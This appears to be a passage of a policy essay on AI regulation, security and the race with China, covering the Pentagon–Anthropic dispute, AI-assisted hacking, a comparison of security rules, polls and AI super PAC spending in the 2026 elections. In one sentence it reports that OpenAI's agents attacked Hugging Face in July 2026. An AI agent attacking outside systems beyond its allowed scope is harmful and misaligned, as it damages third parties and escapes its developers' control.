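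Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, but Amodei still refused.

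On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, a label more typical for companies suspected of ties to adversary governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). He also barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for that wider ban.

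Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He complained that the company had wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If they did, this is the government's best point, because a commander would not want to have to call a supplier during a battle.

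The evidence for the fear of sabotage was weaker. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it. The complaint about the active operation was based on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

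On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos. Officials were not behaving as if they expected Anthropic to sabotage them, although a government can need a product from a company it distrusts.

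### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under each to go to a different court. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, a federal appeals panel in the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | District court, August | Appeals court, September |
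|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because it had no notice beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could then reply |

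The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin read the first law as directed at hidden sabotage by enemies, which is a poor description of a company arguing openly about a contract. The second law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the appeals judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

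The judges also interpreted the facts differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. He thought the argument over the active operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin saw Anthropic as an honest supplier that had only asked a question.

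Judges also differ over how far to defer to the government in wartime. In April the same appeals panel had refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a conflict.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty" when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. His point would hold even if Anthropic were completely trustworthy. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes, and Amodei had offered to help it switch vendors.

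The two rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand, and the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has often opposed regulation of its members, also sided with Anthropic and warned of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The full court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case.

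### What the dispute shows about safety laws

Anthropic's two limits were a supplier's terms, not law, and the Pentagon could avoid them by buying another company's model. The dispute is therefore not evidence that SB 53 or the AI Act has weakened anyone's defences.

It does show that limits on use can deprive an army of a model it values. A law that imposed the same two limits on every developer would have a larger effect, because the Pentagon could not turn to another supplier. But it would also address one of the government's main complaints. Trump and Hegseth objected to unelected executives deciding how the military fights, and that objection would not apply to an act of Congress.

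The appeals ruling contains a more practical warning for people who draft civilian rules. If a law required developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, the models would also refuse some requests from soldiers and government scientists who had good reasons for asking. The law could avoid this by letting developers supply vetted agencies with a less restricted version.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the armed forces lost by giving up Claude, or of the accidents and abuses that the two limits might have prevented, so it's impossible to tell from this case whether the limits made the country more or less secure.

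### Could looser standards weaken the military?

Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". But Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that lower safety standards will give the United States less dependable weapons and infrastructure.

The argument begins with the risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act and below which a society accepts the risk. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop this approach during the Cold War. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then test a design against a limit they had not set themselves.

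Khlaaf and Myers West say that no government has agreed on such thresholds for AI, and that AI companies have set looser ones themselves, citing a race with China. As a result, the military may adopt models without knowing how often they fail. An unreliable model can cause mistakes on the battlefield, and an adversary who learns how it fails can exploit that. Military engineering standards also influence civilian ones, so a lower standard for weapons could eventually mean a lower one for hospitals or power stations.

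Khlaaf and Myers West's argument points to a gap in Hegseth's, since a commander can't know that delay is more dangerous than a faulty model without some estimate of how often the model fails. But an army at war can't treat safety quite as a power company does, because soldiers may die while they wait for a better system. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But a commander who has to choose between a model and an exhausted analyst still needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes.

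The two work for the AI Now Institute, and they accuse both AI companies and AI safety organisations of using engineering terms such as "safety case" so loosely that the terms no longer guarantee much. Their argument therefore supports strict testing of military systems more than it supports SB 53, which lets each company write its own safety framework.

### Theft, hacking and biological weapons

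Abiri makes a broader case for civilian rules. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation worse in the near term, and then to help small groups make biological weapons. He wants developers to assess their models' risks and accept liability for harm, and he wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

The evidence on hacking has grown since he wrote. In April, Lohn told a congressional commission that a Chinese attacker had used Anthropic's technology to break into real organisations, stringing together about twenty AI models (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). The attacker's tools were ordinary, but the AI could keep trying them until it found a gap. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, still called a large AI boost to China's hacking "more hypothetical than realized".

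By September there was more evidence of misuse. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found people in China, Russia and Iran using Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic also described five cases in which users' work could have helped develop biological weapons. Google reported similar attempts to use its Gemini models for hacking and espionage.

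These reports support Abiri's claim that the danger is real, but not his claim that only regulation can meaningfully reduce the near-term risks, since Anthropic and Google found the misuse without a law requiring them to look. A legal duty would matter most for developers who look less carefully or keep quiet about what they find. On biological weapons, "could have supported" describes something far short of a finished weapon. Screening DNA orders may do more good than any rule for AI developers, because it can stop attackers whichever model they used.

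Lohn is also worried about theft. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so a Chinese agency that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be useful to a foreign hacker even without the model. Many of these companies are young and have little experience of resisting skilled spies.

### Senator Murphy's argument about competition

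Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, argues that regulation would help the United States compete. In a 2025 op-ed, reported by Axios, he called it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would make the country lose the AI race with China. He said he wanted the jobs and political power that come from leading the AI market, and American standards for the AI that people use. But he doubted that the country would get these if the industry had its way, because the companies were racing one another for profit. He wanted to regulate AI from the start, as he said the country had done with railways and the internet.

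Murphy's attack on the companies' motives doesn't show that rules would help the country win. He needs a further argument, for example that buyers would trust American models more if someone independent had tested them. A defence ministry or a bank might well trust them more. But if Bresnick is right that companies choose Chinese models mainly for their price and flexibility, a safety rule would not win those customers back. Murphy also went too far in saying that profit is the only value guiding the industry. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million over two limits on military use, though the stand may also have won it customers and staff.

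### Where domestic rules stop working

An American law can require OpenAI to watch for hackers among its customers, but it can't require the same of a developer in Beijing or of someone running a downloaded Chinese model. If American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, a hacker shut out of a dangerous American model in January may be able to find similar abilities in a free Chinese one by July.

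The rule would still have given defenders six months to patch their systems. The value of that time depends on how fast they work. Lohn says that AI can already help write software patches, but that installing them is much harder because some machines can't easily be restarted and a faulty update can crash them. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore help the country's enemies, and a rule that made developers publish flaws quickly could do harm.

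Secrecy is the better protection in such cases. Other dangers require enforcing existing export controls. Lohn wants more money for the office that tracks smuggled chips, and a fully staffed Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has been through layoffs and government shutdowns. Neither measure would put a new duty on AI developers. Distillation is a harder problem because it may not break any American law.

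Domestic rules work best against accidents with domestic models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, and better containment at the American laboratory would have prevented the attack regardless of what Chinese developers were doing.

### Which rules add most to security?

The table compares five kinds of rule by the danger they reduce, their main drawback and how easily an attacker could avoid them by using a foreign model.

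| Kind of rule | Danger it reduces | Main cost | Can an attacker avoid it with a foreign model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity standards for leading developers | Theft of models and lists of software flaws | Engineers' time, perhaps some weeks of delay | No, if the aim is to steal American technology |
| Confidential reports of breaches and accidents | Repeated attacks and accidents at several companies | A little staff time | No, since the reports concern American laboratories |
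| Monitoring for misuse | Hacking and weapons work with American models | Computing power and some customers | Yes, once a foreign model is good enough |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Release of a model without adequate safeguards | Later release | Yes, once a foreign model is good enough |
| Limits on the pace of AI research | Loss of control over very advanced AI | Part of the lead | Not relevant to accidents at home, but foreign laboratories could still have their own |

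Cybersecurity standards have the clearest net security effect, because the delay they cause and the loss they prevent can both be measured in months of lead. Suppose a standard delays a developer by d months and lowers the chance of a successful theft by p, and such a theft would erase t months of the country's lead. The standard protects the lead on average if p × t is greater than d. To use invented numbers, if the delay is half a month and a theft would erase an eight-month lead, p has to exceed 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6 percentage points. If the thief lacked the chips or expertise to gain more than half of the theft's value, p would have to exceed about 12 points. A standard that closed an easy way in could plausibly achieve either reduction.

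Limits on the pace of research are the hardest to judge because their benefit depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Depending on how likely they think that disaster is, people can reasonably accept anything from almost no delay to a large one.

Existing state laws do little to prevent theft. Lohn describes the cybersecurity duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as abstract, and wants specific federal requirements for companies large enough to afford them. He suggests Congress could demand proof of good security before giving AI companies subsidies or relief from other regulations. If Congress does not act, he thinks CISA may be able to issue binding orders under its existing powers. Pipeline and railway companies already have to follow similar cybersecurity directives, which both the Biden and Trump administrations upheld.

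## Has the argument changed laws and public opinion?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned about China for months, and then Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. That sequence of events doesn't show that the warnings persuaded him. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. The decision-maker gave the argument as a reason.
2. The text changed after someone made the argument, in the direction the argument favoured.
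3. Other explanations fit the timing and the details less well.
4. Similar proposals that never met the argument ended differently.

No single test is decisive. Politicians sometimes give reasons that sound better than their real ones, and a drafter who changes a bill the day after hearing the argument about China may also have just heard about compliance costs.

### Seven cases compared

In the table, a link is strong if the case passes the first two tests and no rival explanation clearly fits better. It is partial if some direct evidence points to the argument but other reasons could explain the result. It is weak if the argument lost or something else explains the outcome better. The European and British rows concern dependence on foreign suppliers as well as the race with China.

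| Case | Did the decision-maker cite it? | Did the text change its way? | Do other explanations fit less well? | Did similar cases without it end differently? | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No | Somewhat, but mainly over liability and enforcement | No, doubts about the science fit better | No such case; SB 53 met the argument and passed | Weak |
| SB 53 | No, Newsom signed it | Little sign of it; Wiener had already left out the disputed duties | No, the earlier veto explains the narrower bill | No, Illinois passed a similar law with OpenAI's support | Weak |
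| 2025 moratorium | Its sponsors did, but they lost | No, the Senate removed it | No, loyalty to Trump's budget explains the House vote as well | No such case; a second attempt with the argument also failed | Weak |
| May 2026 order | Yes | Yes, a 90-day review became a 30-day one | Partly, since Sacks also feared compulsory licensing | No close comparison | Strong |
| AI Act negotiations | Partly, alongside other reasons | Partly, but binding duties stayed | No, costs to European developers fit as well | No close comparison | Partial |
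| Digital Omnibus | Mostly in speeches | Yes, some duties start later | No, late technical standards fit better | No close comparison | Weak |
| British AI bill | Not at first, but a minister did in December 2026 | Ministers never introduced a bill | No, growth policy and copyright fit about as well | No such case; the EU had similar fears and legislated | Partial |

No case clearly passes the fourth test. Some version of the argument has come up in nearly every prominent fight over AI rules since 2023, so there are few fights without it to compare against. Even a strong link between the argument and an outcome therefore doesn't prove that the argument caused it.

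The argument's clearest success is the May 2026 order. Trump refused to sign it, citing the US lead over China, and later approved a weaker version. Kahn cites a *Washington Post* report that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should test the models, and that dispute alone could have held up the order. But the White House had already invited executives to the signing, which weakens this explanation.

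Popularity doesn't explain Trump's refusal either. The next day the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. It is harder to rule out that Trump refused as a favour to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and gave China as the reason. Whatever his reason, the effect on a voluntary review was modest.

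The argument failed most clearly with the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1, although worries about losing state laws explain much of that vote. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said in Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* that the competition with China is real, but that people use it to "unlock" other policies, including preemption, that should be evaluated on their own merits. A senator could believe everything Ted Cruz said about China and still think a ten-year moratorium was a bad response.

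The argument's effect on the British bill is the hardest to judge. Jonathan Reynolds's warning about losing access to frontier models came in December 2026, nearly two years after other ministers delayed the bill, so it is poor evidence of what they thought at the time. Fear of losing access can also influence ministers without leaving a record, since they may expect a threat that no American official has made. Drafts of the bill and letters between departments might settle the question.

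### Effects the table misses

All seven cases in the table became public fights. The table would miss any legislator who heard the argument in private and decided not to write a bill.

In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia talked about the dispute while campaigning for the state Senate, won his race and said he would keep working on AI policy. A legislator in a weaker position might have given up quietly. The pressure was part of the administration's campaign against state AI laws. Trump had justified that campaign by the race with China, but that doesn't show which arguments officials used with Fiefia.

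Sponsors may also weaken a bill before they publish it. Talk about China may have been one reason Wiener asked for less in SB 53. But Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, blame SB 1047's trouble on its early perjury penalties and its unfamiliar legal language, which might have had far-reaching effects on open models. A sponsor who took their advice would have written a narrower bill even if nobody had mentioned China.

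The race argument may have had its largest effects on export controls, which the table omits because they are not safety rules. Transformer links the Biden administration's focus on restricting China's chips to a belief that whoever built AGI first could dominate permanently. The argument still wins votes in Congress for such restrictions. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require certain chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race", Roll Call reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the race when he attacked Trump for selling chips to China. Legislators seem more willing to accept the argument for restricting China than for giving up a rule at home.

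The argument may also prevent international agreements. Abiri writes that a government that thinks it is in a race will be wary of binding limits, fearing they will restrain it more than its rival. If he is right, the argument has stopped governments from even trying to negotiate some treaties. But governments avoid binding limits for many other reasons, and the United States and China began a dialogue on AI incidents in 2026 while still competing.

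### What voters choose

When polls ask Americans to choose between AI safety rules and the race with China, most choose the rules. In March 2025 Change Research, which works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,299 registered voters. A majority overall and in each party preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which a majority of American voters still wanted stricter rules, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats and independents did, but more of them favored it than opposed it.

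The two questions describe different harms. Lower competitiveness is an economic loss, which voters may be willing to accept. Ceding the lead sounds more serious, but the word "potentially" softens it, and voters may not imagine anything like the military defeat that Leopold Aschenbrenner fears. Voters might answer differently if a question described a Chinese superintelligence or an AI-assisted biological attack.

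Support for the race looks stronger when a poll question mentions no trade-off. In spring 2025, RAND asked members of its American Life Panel to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Roll Call reports that 37% chose "critical". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* adds that men and older people gave higher ratings, and concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. But RAND did not ask what people would give up for leadership, so someone could rate it 10 and still choose stricter rules in the Change Research poll.

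Adding a third option also changes the result. In an older poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by Time, pollsters included the option of developing AI with guardrails, between free rein for the industry and a halt. Respondents overwhelmingly preferred it. In the same poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Many Americans evidently take the rivalry seriously but don't see it as a reason to leave developers unregulated.

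Poll questions can also present national security as a reason for regulation. When the Future of Life Institute asked Republicans whether the government should be able to block models that pose a national security threat, 87% said yes, eight percentage points more than supported testing. It is hard to oppose stopping a threat, but the mention of security may not account for the whole difference, because one question was about blocking models and the other was about testing them.

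The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, also had an interest in the results of a survey it paid for. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March 2026 that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support in the survey than the view that America must lead China in technology. The finding agrees with Change Research's, but comparing the popularity of separate goals does not show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

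Some voters may not accept the premise that the United States leads in AI. More than a third of Americans think China already leads, according to a Pew survey described by Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. Asking them whether to risk the American lead makes little sense, though their belief could make a call to catch up more persuasive.

Polls outside the United States focus less on the AI race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Average support was highest in China, Britain and the United States and somewhat lower in Germany. Political ideology made no clear difference. The question didn't mention a foreign rival or delay, so the results don't show how Britons or Germans would weigh regulation against dependence on American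 models.

### Experiments on persuasion

In 2018, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, tested whether arguments change people's minds in a survey experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three short messages or none. One message called for the United States to stay ahead of China, another warned of the dangers of an arms race, and the third appealed to common humanity. Everyone then rated two statements, one in favour of more investment in military AI and the other in favour of cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

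GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages had little effect. The call to stay ahead, which is closest to the race argument, had no clear effect. The exception was the warning about an arms race, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. The experiment took place years before ChatGPT and included no questions about safety rules. Reading a paragraph in a survey is also a much weaker influence than months of speeches and advertisements.

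In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank on AI to test messages on state legislators. They sent each of about 7,300 legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error (Schiff and Schiff 2024).

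The researchers then counted how many offices clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails and expert information raised it by 28%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 13.4%. In both parties, legislators responded about equally to the competition and ethics emails.

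The China story therefore got politicians' attention, but it had no special advantage over a story about a wrongful arrest. The experiment is limited as evidence about the security argument because clicking on a link doesn't show that a politician would vote against a bill, and because the competition emails combined economics with geopolitics. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) treats those as separate ways of presenting AI, along with ethics. An email about military defeat might have done better or worse than one about economic competition.

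Repetition may also weaken the argument. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained at a hearing in January 2026 that talk of winning the race with China had become commonplace, and asked what strategies went with it. Samm Sacks of New America told Capelouto that the term "China security issue" loses its meaning when it is applied to everything.

### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Much of it supported candidates who were likely to win anyway, so a high win rate in those races is weak evidence of what the money achieved. Sledge found that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

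Leading the Future wants light regulation, while Public First wants safety rules. The table shows some of the races in which either group spent heavily. The figures come from Stan, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina | Leading the Future, at least $500,000 for each candidate | All three won |
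| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
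| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, as Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) noted in May. Bores, the candidate it spent the most to defeat, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed safety rules. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on that race and lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of its headline figure of $250 million to the cryptocurrency industry, so the total is a poor guide to either network.

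The elections are also a poor test of the race argument because the networks seem to have rarely used it in appeals to voters. The ads that Koltai studied often left out AI, and it is unclear how many mentioned China. Leading the Future's ad for Chris Gober in Texas did mention China. The Texas Tribune reported that the ad cost about $372,000 to air and that Gober won his primary. An affiliate of Public First advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed a losing candidate in Kansas. It promoted AI and warned about regulation by two American politicians, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

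Candidates on the other side often talked about technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which paid advertising called for holding the industry to account. It found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned large technology companies. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has reason to emphasize the message's success.

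The new ads mostly linked the industry to the cost of living and political corruption, and much of the voters' anger was about data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call before the election that talk of a race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he noted that voters facing a similar trade-off over the war in Iran were mostly refusing to accept higher energy prices in return for national security. He had not seen candidates campaigning hard on AI safety. A vote against a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills is almost no evidence of whether the voter wants outside audits of frontier models.
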